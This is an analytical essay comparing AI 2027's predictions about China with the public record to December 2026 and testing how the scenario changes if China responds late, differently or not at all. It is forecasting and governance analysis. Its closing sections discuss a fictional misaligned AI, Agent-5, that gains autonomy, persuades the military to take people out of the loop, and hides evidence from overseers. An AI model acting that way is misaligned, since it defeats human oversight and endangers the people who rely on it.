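Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret programme. If such a programme would have a 90% chance of staying hidden, seeing no sign of it should lower their estimate only to about 18%. If it would have a 10% chance of staying hidden, their estimate should fall to about 2%. A few dozen researchers with an ordinary datacentre might have close to a 90% chance of staying hidden, but the chance for a project as large and concentrated as the one in *AI 2027* would be much closer to 10%.

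## What China has done up to December 2026

*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2026 China would decide to pool its best researchers and compute in one national project. This was the first of the paper's main predictions for China, and the only one due by December 2026. No such project is publicly known. The Chinese government has promoted AI throughout the economy and begun talks with Washington, while Chinese companies have kept their public models within a few months of American ones.

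In the table, "another form" means that China did something related to the prediction but likely to affect the race differently.

| Indicator | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Public record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised research | Researchers start joining a state-led collective in mid-2026 | Companies still compete, with help from the state | Not publicly seen |
| Pooled compute | The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute | A national network shares spare capacity among many users | Another form |
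| State ownership | The state takes control of AI development | DeepSeek is reportedly partly state-owned | Another form |
| Chip supply and share of world compute | Chips are scarce, and China has 12% of the world's AI compute | Chips are scarce, and companies rent many of them abroad | Shortage happened; share not publicly seen |
| Theft or copying of models | Spies steal an American model's weights in February 2027 | American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models' answers | Copying in another form; theft not publicly seen, and not yet due |
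| Capability gap | About six months in mid-2026 | About three months between public models in December | Happened, roughly |
| Official language | Leaders decide they can no longer ignore the race to AGI | Modest interest in AGI and stronger warnings about losing control | Another form |
| Negotiation | China seeks an arms control treaty in August 2027 | Talks and an alert channel, with no limits on AI | Another form, and early |

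### Companies and the state

China's AI developers spent 2026 competing for customers and investors. Zhipu and MiniMax had recently listed on the stock market, and Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology, expected Moonshot to follow. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), he and other specialists discussed China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026 and which guides policy until 2030.

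Under the plan, leading companies are supposed to get "greater autonomy" over their technical approach, partners and spending when they work on state-funded projects, which is hard to reconcile with ordering them into a single collective. The government influences them mainly through money. According to Charles Sun, another contributor to the forum, the finance ministry has proposed that officials evaluating bids treat domestic products as 20% cheaper, so a Chinese supplier's bid of 100 million yuan would count as 80 million. Subsidies have also reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some datacentres that use Chinese AI chips. Sun concluded that the state was not telling companies which models to build.

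The number of developers has fallen, but probably for commercial reasons. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai in July, exhibited far fewer models than the previous year, when there were more than 100. Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so weaker companies struggle to survive even if nobody orders them to merge.

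DeepSeek is the best evidence that the state is getting more involved. Graylin and colleagues report that it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Its value rests on its reputation as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will support it. They do not give the size of the stake or name the body that holds it, which matters because a small investment by a local fund would be much weaker evidence of state involvement than control by a central ministry.

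State investment is also common among Chinese start-ups. Central and local governments want shares in them, but companies that hope to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a company that the Chinese state partly owns. DeepSeek's ownership therefore doesn't show that Beijing has nationalised AI research. It might make a later takeover easier, since the government would already have a formal role in one of the country's best developers.

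### The national computing network

In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to keep building a National Unified Computing Power Network, which would pool compute by sending work to datacentres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to DigiChina's forum, interprets this as a response to American export controls. If China cannot buy enough advanced chips, it can at least make fuller use of the ones it has.

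China could use its datacentres much more efficiently. Local governments built them to meet official targets, often without checking local demand, and many state-owned companies run their own small ones. Schaefer cites an estimate that the rate of cloud use is about 28% in China, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

This kind of pooling helps many users get some compute, but it would do little for a project like the one in *AI 2027*, where planners take compute away from most users to help one. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so they work best close together. If 100 datacentres each had 5,000 idle chips, the combined half a million chips could run separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions or analysing medical images, but they could not easily train one enormous model.

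Other parts of the plan come closer to the prediction. The government intends to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. Triolo also expects it to help decide who gets the extra advanced chips that SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, is likely to produce in Shanghai. If officials can choose which companies receive scarce chips, they could later favour a national project without seizing anything. So far the plan suggests that officials will have more influence over compute, but not that they will concentrate it in one place.

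### Chips at home and abroad

*AI 2027* was right that China would be short of chips. People working with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin and colleagues that they were about two generations behind the best international ones, and one described them as "less than H100". Engineers also have to spend time adapting models to run on Huawei's chips. Projections cited in the US Congress suggest that China will be able to match Nvidia's H200 in 2028. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so the lag would be about four years, compared with three in the scenario.

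Chinese developers can train models on domestic chips, but they have had trouble doing so. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the authorities reportedly pressed it to train its next model on Huawei hardware. The attempt ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and problems with Huawei's software, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). By July 2026, Zhipu had trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. This is progress, but training a version of one model on domestic chips is weaker evidence than a company doing all its most important training on them.

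Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips so that they behave more like one computer. This should help with training but does much less to reduce the cost of running a finished model. Huawei planned to complete the full system in the last quarter of 2026. Triolo thought its first users would be Huawei itself, telecom companies and cloud providers backed by the state, because independent developers with access to Nvidia chips would prefer to keep using them.

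Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Smuggling may add to the supply, as *AI 2027* predicted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing in December that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

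Chinese companies rent some of their compute abroad, which makes the prediction about China's share of world compute hard to check. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts towards China's share if we measure by user, but not if we measure by location. The difference matters because the Chinese government could move chips in China to a protected site at Tianwan, but could not move chips that a foreign company owns abroad. If Chinese companies used 12% of the world's AI compute and rented a quarter of that abroad, the government could concentrate at most 9%, and the US might be able to cut off the other 3%.

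### Copying without stealing the weights

The theft of an American model is forecast for February 2027, so its absence does not yet count against the forecast. American companies have instead complained about distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, for example to make a cheaper version of a large one.

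OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models on a large scale without permission. Similar accusations have been made against Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The commission's staff describe companies using fraudulent accounts and services that hide where requests come from. But a reader commenting on a forecast by the group Sentinel noted that Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were reportedly using OpenAI's and Google's models openly, as commercial customers.

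Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have stayed close because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the export controls, and distillation. Anthropic can see suspicious activity on its own accounts, so it is well placed to know that distillation happens. It is less able to judge how much distillation helps, and it has a commercial interest in persuading Washington to restrict its competitors. The commission's staff rely partly on the companies' accusations, so their bulletin is not fully independent confirmation.

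Distillation differs from the theft in *AI 2027* in ways that affect the race:

- **What the copier gets.** A thief with the weights can run the original model at once. A company that distils has to train its own model, which may match the original on familiar tasks and still be worse at unfamiliar ones.
- **Which models it can reach.** A spy might steal a model that its developer has never released. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can question.
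- **How the victim can respond.** A developer can close suspicious accounts or limit what its model reveals. It cannot take back stolen weights.

Distillation may therefore help Chinese companies keep up with the models Americans sell, but it can't give them the private system that is speeding up an American company's research. Companies also seem to do it on their own initiative. The commission's staff found that Chinese leaders had put less pressure on companies over how they train their models than over which chips they use. That suggests officials tolerate distillation, which is much less than ordering a theft.

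### How far behind Chinese models are

Judging by publicly available models, China is closer to the United States than *AI 2027* forecast. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and Kokotajlo and colleagues placed even OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about as close to the leaders as they expected a strong American company to be.

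The gap is wider in hacking, the skill that gives the scenario's AIs some of their earliest influence on international politics. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October. Part of the difference from Raschka's figure may come from new models that appeared in the two months between the estimates, but models that are close on average can also be much further apart in one important skill.

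Both estimates cover only public models, so they may understate the gap if American developers are holding back better ones or offering them only to selected customers. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good model in June and releases it in July. The releases are three months apart, even though the Chinese company finished its model five months after the American one.

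Distillation could also make a Chinese model look more capable than it is. If its developer trained it on an American model's answers to questions like those in a benchmark, it may score almost as well as the American model on that benchmark without being nearly as useful for new research. If progress runs at twice the ordinary pace, as METR found at Anthropic, a three-month lead amounts to about six months of ordinary progress.

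The gap could also be smaller. Raschka's calculation covers open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its models more closed. Chinese companies may also have better models that they haven't released. American companies probably hold back more, because open-weight developers depend on releases to attract users, but outsiders cannot measure how much either side holds back.

Chip supply may determine how long the gap stays small. Sentinel gave a 73% chance that by March 2027 China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable, defined as one scoring at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One of its forecasters thought Chinese models would reach that level if current trends continued, but that a physical shortage of chips could prevent this.

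### AI Plus and the line about AGI

AI Plus, the government's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, covers science, industry, culture, public services and government. The 15th Five-Year Plan builds on it and mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, from 2021. It also promises to "win the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. AI has clearly become a national priority, though this doesn't mean that advanced general AI has.

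The plan contains one line on the subject, in which the government encourages researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as Qian translates it in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Johanna Costigan's translation for DigiChina instead uses "general-purpose AI", which could simply mean a system with many uses. Qian replies that this was a safe interpretation when officials used the Chinese term in 2017, but no longer is, because the new plan mentions general-purpose large models separately, and there would be little reason to list both if they meant the same thing.

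Even on Qian's interpretation, the commitment is modest. AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary or in the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year. Costigan infers that officials consider AGI worth pursuing over several years but not urgent. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will soon change everything.

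Chinese scientists have been trying to increase that interest. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI will need to perceive and act in the physical world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Some of the plan's technical terms closely resemble those that leading scientists had already used to describe routes to AGI, which is evidence that scientists are influencing the leadership. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, hawks in the Communist Party persuade the General Secretary that he is losing a race.

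Many of these scientists also expect to get there by a different route, in which AI learns from robots that act in the world and the results feed back into the next version. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a test of this approach in Wuhan and plans to extend it nationwide. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to industry constraints and government policy. A feedback loop that runs through factories and robots would be much slower than one in software, but it would make better use of China's manufacturing.

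Some Chinese developers are also working on the faster kind, though they don't call it that. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of AI agents' work back into training, and reported that it had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither presented its work as a route to AGI. Qian therefore warns against using official language to judge how hard China is pushing, since companies have good commercial reasons to automate research whatever their government believes.

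### Warnings about losing control

During 2026, Chinese leaders changed how they talked about AI risk more than how they talked about AGI. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi spoke about keeping AI safe and controllable. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

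On 3 November, China's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Later that month, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

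In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary does not openly act on fears of misalignment until November 2027, when China is losing badly. The real warnings came a year earlier, before any comparable crisis, and they weaken the assumption that a Chinese government that takes AGI seriously will only want to build it faster.

The warnings' effect on what companies do is less clear. Graylin found in July that Chinese developers mostly treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules, and that regulators were mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed and described a growing network of laboratories and institutes that test advanced models, including for catastrophic risks. But he found little public evidence that the most technically capable of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could force a company to submit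 a model before release.

The new legislation could strengthen that network or mostly add content controls. An essay in a party journal is not a government decision. The best evidence of a policy change would be a rule that made a Chinese company delay or withdraw a powerful model because people might lose control of it.

### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced the main results on AI, which were the incident channel and the regular talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during economic consultations shortly before that meeting.

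ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the agreement. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". The governments also left more important details open. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

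Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined a wider agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, both leaders spoke in favour of cooperation, but Xinhua's account of their meeting includes no new agreement on AI. At the APEC summit there, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026).

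China has therefore been willing to talk earlier than in the scenario, but the talks are much less ambitious. In the scenario, China wants a treaty in August 2027 because it is falling behind. The real agreements do not limit compute, delay any model or allow inspections. They could reduce the chance that one country mistakes an accident for an attack, but either country could comply with them while developing AI as fast as it liked.

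Chinese participants' requests in Shanghai also suggest that slowing down was not their main concern. They most often asked that Washington remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Both would probably help China develop AI faster. Several did support an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doubted that the United States would keep its promises.

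The chip dispute was still unresolved when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) thought the two sides would start with farm trade because AI and chips were more contentious. The two leaders expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

### How AI 2027 was received in China

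Chinese readers could discuss *AI 2027* almost as soon as it appeared in April 2025. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine articles, videos and discussions, most of them from the first few days. The original website was accessible in China without special software, even though one of the scenario's endings includes the overthrow of the Communist Party.

Many Chinese versions of the scenario left out the US–China rivalry. An article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, removed every event involving China from its timeline. One video account posted the first part of an interview with two of the authors, stopping before the section on the race with China. A blogger who called the scenario science fiction retold it more faithfully, including the theft and Taiwan, but the post had only 24 readers after two weeks.

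Many readers who discussed China's role in the forecast objected to it. A question about the forecast received more than 155,000 views on Zhihu, a popular discussion site. One user was critical of the forecast but took it more seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before. Others suspected that it was an attempt to influence American policy. One blogger kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that China had done so ahead of schedule.

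The researchers who collected these reactions suggested that censorship might reveal what the government thinks about AGI. If Beijing came to see AGI as a national security issue, it might block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control of discussion at home and issue its own account of China's ambitions. They did not see this in April 2025. Writers had probably censored themselves, and most of the posts had too few readers to worry the authorities. Censorship is worth monitoring, but it is weak evidence of the government's views, because Chinese censors might remove a story about the party's overthrow even if no one in government cared about AGI.

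### Not awake, or following closely

The record supports two interpretations. Under the first, China's leaders still see AI as a way to raise productivity and cope with a shrinking workforce, and they consider AGI a distant research topic. The omission of AGI from the work report and the absence of a national project support this interpretation. The warnings about human survival are harder for it to explain, but one part of the state can worry about a technology before the rest changes its plans.

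On the second interpretation, Chinese leaders understand that AI could be decisive but have chosen a different response from the one in *AI 2027*. They want AI in every industry, and they are content for Chinese companies to stay a few months behind the Americans at much lower cost. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, argues that Xi's emphasis on open AI implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

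One reported policy fits the second interpretation better. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meeting with companies about limiting foreign access to the best ones. Such limits would reduce Chinese developers' revenue, a growing share of which comes from foreign customers. A government would be more willing to accept that loss if it thought the models had strategic value. But company leaders in Shanghai said they had felt no pressure to keep their models closed. They may not have known about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than the reports suggested.

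The second interpretation may also be wrong because China's approach could reflect a chip shortage rather than a strategy. A country without enough advanced chips has to emphasise efficiency, open models and practical uses, whatever its leaders would prefer. A larger supply of domestic chips would help show which explanation is right. If the government had plenty of chips, spreading them across the economy would suggest a real preference, while sending them to one AGI project would suggest that the earlier restraint came from the shortage.

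So far, there is no public sign that China's leadership has made AGI a priority. Its priority is AI in general, and Chinese companies are close behind American ones. The second interpretation fits this behaviour well, but there is not enough evidence that Beijing planned all of it as a response to AGI.

If more than 80% of new chips were going to a single site, as they eventually do in the scenario, other Chinese companies would notice the shortage. The start of such a project would be easier to miss, because in the scenario the companies share only ideas for the first months. A private order to cooperate, given in the second half of 2026, might have produced little public evidence by December. Outsiders also cannot see a theft that the victim has not discovered or disclosed, or models that Chinese companies have not released.

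Much of the evidence comes from a small group of people. Triolo contributed both to the DigiChina forum and to the report from Shanghai, and Loke had already argued that China was not racing to AGI. Their sources were often people willing to talk to foreign visitors at a conference. These sources can describe the chips their companies use and the rules they follow, but they may know no more than anyone else about what Xi has decided.

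## How the scenario changes if China's response is late, different or absent

*AI 2027* has China starting a national AI project in mid-2026, but by December there was no public sign of the project it describes. To see how much the forecast depends on that project, we can remove China's moves from the scenario one at a time and check which later events still have a cause. This tests only the scenario's logic, because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the causes and real events often have several.

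### Removing one move at a time

If China never responded, it would not pool its compute or order the theft of Agent-2, though its spies would presumably keep collecting algorithmic secrets.

| Event in *AI 2027* | If China never pools its compute | If China never steals Agent-2 | If China never awakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain automates its research (2026–27) | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain (late 2026) | Stands | Stands | Stands |
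| OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house (January 2027) | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| China steals Agent-2 (February 2027) | Stands, but helps China less | Gone | Gone |
| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team (February 2027) | Stands | Loses its main cause | Loses its main cause |
| The US launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan (February 2027) | Stands | Gone | Gone |
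| The White House plans to give OpenBrain its competitors' datacentres if necessary (August 2027) | Weaker | Weaker | Loses its main cause |
| A leak and public anger lead to the Oversight Committee (October 2027) | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| The committee hears that China is two months behind (October 2027) | Weaker | Weaker | Gone |

If China did not pool its chips, DeepCent would be much slower. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, while Google had about 15%. Suppose DeepCent had 2.5% of world compute in August 2027 instead of 10%. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a company with a quarter of the compute for experiments improves its algorithms about 54% as fast. If it can also run only a quarter as many AI researchers, the figure falls to 25%. DeepCent would then improve its algorithms at roughly 2.5 to 5 times the ordinary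 pace instead of 10 times, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain.

The theft could still happen, because the spies inside OpenBrain do not need a giant datacentre at Tianwan. But DeepCent would have fewer chips to run the stolen model on, and American cyberattacks would probably hurt it more, because less of its compute would be at a protected site.

Without the theft, the American military would still be interested in AI. Just before the theft, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities because of the model's hacking ability. Officials discuss nationalising the company, and the President decides against it but adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract. All this would still happen. But the government would lose its main reason for putting military and intelligence staff inside OpenBrain, and officials would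 have much less reason to feel they were already in an arms race.

The theft may also affect who is still at OpenBrain when the warning signs appear. By May 2027, the Pentagon contract requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and employees sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. Some of them would probably have gone anyway, because the President had begun tightening security before the theft. But with less alarm about spies, more of the people likely to object to Agent-4 might still have been there in October.

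OpenBrain also has reasons for secrecy that don't depend on China. It decides not to release Agent-2 in January, mainly because it wants to use the model for its own research and partly because the model is dangerous. Russia tries and fails to steal the model in February, so OpenBrain would need to guard the weights even if China were not interested.

If China never responds, the research feedback loop still runs, because no step OpenBrain takes from automated coding to Agent-4 depends on China. Agent-4 would probably still be misaligned, because OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and can check its honesty in only a few areas. Misalignment, job losses and the growing power of a private company would still give the White House reason to set up the Oversight Committee.

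China's absence could matter most in the vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. It would remove one of the two main arguments for continuing, leaving only the claim that the evidence is inconclusive, and two changed votes would reverse the result. However, someone could still warn about a close competitor by pointing to an American company instead of DeepCent.

### The nearest competitor at home

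Kokotajlo and colleagues initially place the other American AI companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. If that were still true in October 2027, removing China would increase OpenBrain's lead over its nearest competitor from two months to between three and nine, a gain of one to seven months. Later in the story, in July 2027, the trailing American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind. With that gap, the gain would be about four months.

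An extra month could allow much more safety research during a takeoff than at other times. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a safer model that speeds up research 20-fold. If that model sped up safety research as much, an extra month would be worth 20 months of ordinary work. Nobody knows whether it would, since some safety tests take time however many AIs work on them.

The calculation assumes that the gap between American companies stays the same, but OpenBrain's faster algorithmic progress should widen it and leaks should narrow it. In May 2027 OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and the AI Futures Project thinks such leaks help keep all the big companies within about a year of one another. Washington's measures against Chinese spies, such as wiretapping employees, would also stop some of these leaks. If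 China never stole Agent-2, OpenBrain might therefore lose more secrets to American competitors, and the domestic gap could fall below three months.

The real gap already seems smaller than that. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, but that the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166 on the index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At 15 points a year, the rate before the recent acceleration, two points is about seven weeks of progress.

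The order also changes quickly. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's best model 50. By 17 November, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Which company is ahead also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but did badly at software engineering. Lee had found a similar split, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The lead in software engineering probably matters more for a takeoff.

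The differences are smaller still when people choose between two models' answers. Stanford HAI (2026) reported chess-style ratings from March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,481 for OpenAI, the fourth-ranked American company, and 1,449 for Alibaba. Under the usual chess formula, Anthropic's model would win about 53% of comparisons with OpenAI's and about 58% with Alibaba's. Voters' preferences are a poor measure of research ability, but they affect which company gets customers.

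On these figures, removing China today would not lengthen the leader's lead, because the second-placed company is American and a few weeks behind, while the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of *AI 2027*, starts from a similar position, with OpenBrain about a month ahead of its competitors and DeepCent more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2.

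These rankings leave out unreleased models, so the true gaps could be larger. An American competitor also differs from DeepCent because Washington could order two American companies to slow down together but cannot give orders to a Chinese one.

### A late response

How much a delay matters depends on when takeoff happens and how long it lasts. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and China needs about a year to bring its best researchers together. If it started in mid-2027, it would finish after the takeoff was over, so a response one year late would help DeepCent little more than no response at all. If takeoff came in the 2030s, a one-year delay would hardly matter.

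In the longer version, Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China's leaders begin to act in late 2026, only a few months later than in *AI 2027*, but they fear falling behind commercially. American companies are using their revenue to build better AI, which brings in more revenue, while Chinese companies struggle with domestic chips. Beijing raises its support for the chip industry from about $40 billion a year to $120 billion, or from 1% to 3% of the national budget. It does not merge its AI companies or build a secret research site.

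Those subsidies are a response to American AI, but they do not make advanced general AI a top national priority. China's awakening in that sense arguably comes in late 2033, when news of a method that lets AI learn on the job makes both governments suspect that an "AI Endgame" is beginning. By then, AI has been doing all the coding at the leading companies for most of a year. In *AI 2027*, China's awakening comes about nine months before AI takes over the coding.

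By 2033, the early spending on chips has had time to work. Dean measures China's progress partly against ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

| Date | China's position in Dean's story |
|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Mass-produces chips like America's of 2020, about 13 years behind ASML |
| Early 2031 | Mass-produces much more advanced chips, about 8 years behind ASML, with half the West's output after adjusting for quality |
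| Early 2032 | Has 200 million robots, compared with 40 million in the United States |
| Early 2034 | Overtakes the West in AI chip production |

In 2034, American companies spend two to three times as much on AI chips as Chinese companies, but they pay $2,500 for the equivalent of an H100 while Chinese companies pay $500. China therefore gets 1.7 to 2.5 times as much new compute each year as the US. Dean's production figures imply a smaller change. China's output starts at half the West's in 2031 and grows eightfold while the West's grows fourfold, so China only draws level. Even so, in about 2025 China was producing only a tenth as much as the West.

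In the fast-takeoff branch, China cannot use its factories in time. Its spies obtain the leading American company's algorithms and code, but it struggles to repeat a training run that took more than six months and used huge amounts of customer data. In the slow branch, where takeoff lasts about two and a half years, China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, with the United States four months behind. Dean also expects a fast takeoff to leave less time for safety work, so people lose control of AI in the branch where the United States wins.

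The fast branch also shows how competition from other companies could hurry the leading American company even when China is well behind. Two other American companies automate coding two months after the first. The leader spends about two months working out how to make its next AI care about people, then goes ahead partly because it fears that other companies have discovered or stolen its new method.

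The AI Futures Project also expects a later takeoff to favour China, although it thinks Washington could counter this by strictly enforcing its chip controls. If enforcement is poor, the project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If it is strict, the lead could be large in 2027 and last until 2035 or beyond. A late Chinese response is therefore a sign of weakness only if takeoff comes soon.

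Dean has since become less confident about the chips and, after talking to experts, thought there was only about a 30% chance that China would develop its chipmaking machines as fast as in the story. One reader objected that an industrial lead matters less if the weaker country can still threaten terrible damage. The reader argued that North Korea deterred an American attack in 1994 because it could destroy Seoul with ordinary artillery.

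### A close follower with open models

China seems to be responding differently from the forecast. Its companies stay some months behind the Americans, and many of them give their models away. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months, and describes it as remarkable that the gap has stayed so stable when developers of open models have far smaller budgets.

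These estimates depend heavily on which tests are used. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, with 60% of the score based on private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. We would expect a wider gap if some open models had been trained on material resembling the public tests, but the new index also covers different skills, which may explain the change instead.

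In *AI 2027*, a follower that relied on copying public models would have little to copy when it mattered most. OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-1 in late 2026, then nothing better until Agent-3-mini in July 2027. A Chinese company four months behind would release a similar model in November, which could not threaten OpenBrain's lead because OpenBrain already has Agent-5 by then.

Even if Beijing had no AGI project, a Chinese model with openly released weights could still be very dangerous. In AI 2027, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini could help amateurs make biological weapons if retrained to do so. The government thinks that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain can limit this danger because the model runs only on its own servers, but a company that had released the weights could not get them back. The main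 risk from China would then be what other people might do with its models.

Some dangerous skills are already spreading this way. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026 found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

A close follower is also harder to include in a treaty. Two governments can agree to stop a project at a known site and send inspectors, but they cannot inspect every computer that holds a downloaded model. Limits on large datacentres would still restrict how many copies anyone could run and how large a successor they could train.

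The follower's lag would probably grow during a fast takeoff unless its own research sped up almost as much as OpenBrain's. Its open models would help speed up that research, but a chip shortage would slow it down. Following closely is therefore a much better strategy in a slow takeoff.

A follower might also move ahead if it could buy enough chips. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China uses American compute to catch up with or overtake the United States. Anthropic's commercial interest in tighter export controls is a reason for caution here too.

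### No response

If Beijing never made AGI a priority, Chinese AI companies would still exist, but DeepCent would be just one more developer trailing the leader, and the worst dangers would come from inside the United States.

With no Chinese project, two decisions that benefit the misaligned AI would be harder to justify. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy partly because it sees a chance to beat China. In 2028, Agent-5 uses warnings about new Chinese weapons to persuade the American military to take people out of the loop.

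Agent-5 could gain power without those excuses, though probably more slowly. It also offers profitable products, better-run power plants and help with lobbying. By the end of 2027, senior officials increasingly rely on its advice. In 2028, most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories, which might make economic sense even in a peaceful world. A slower takeover would give people more time to notice a problem, but Agent-5 is already hiding the evidence that might alarm them.

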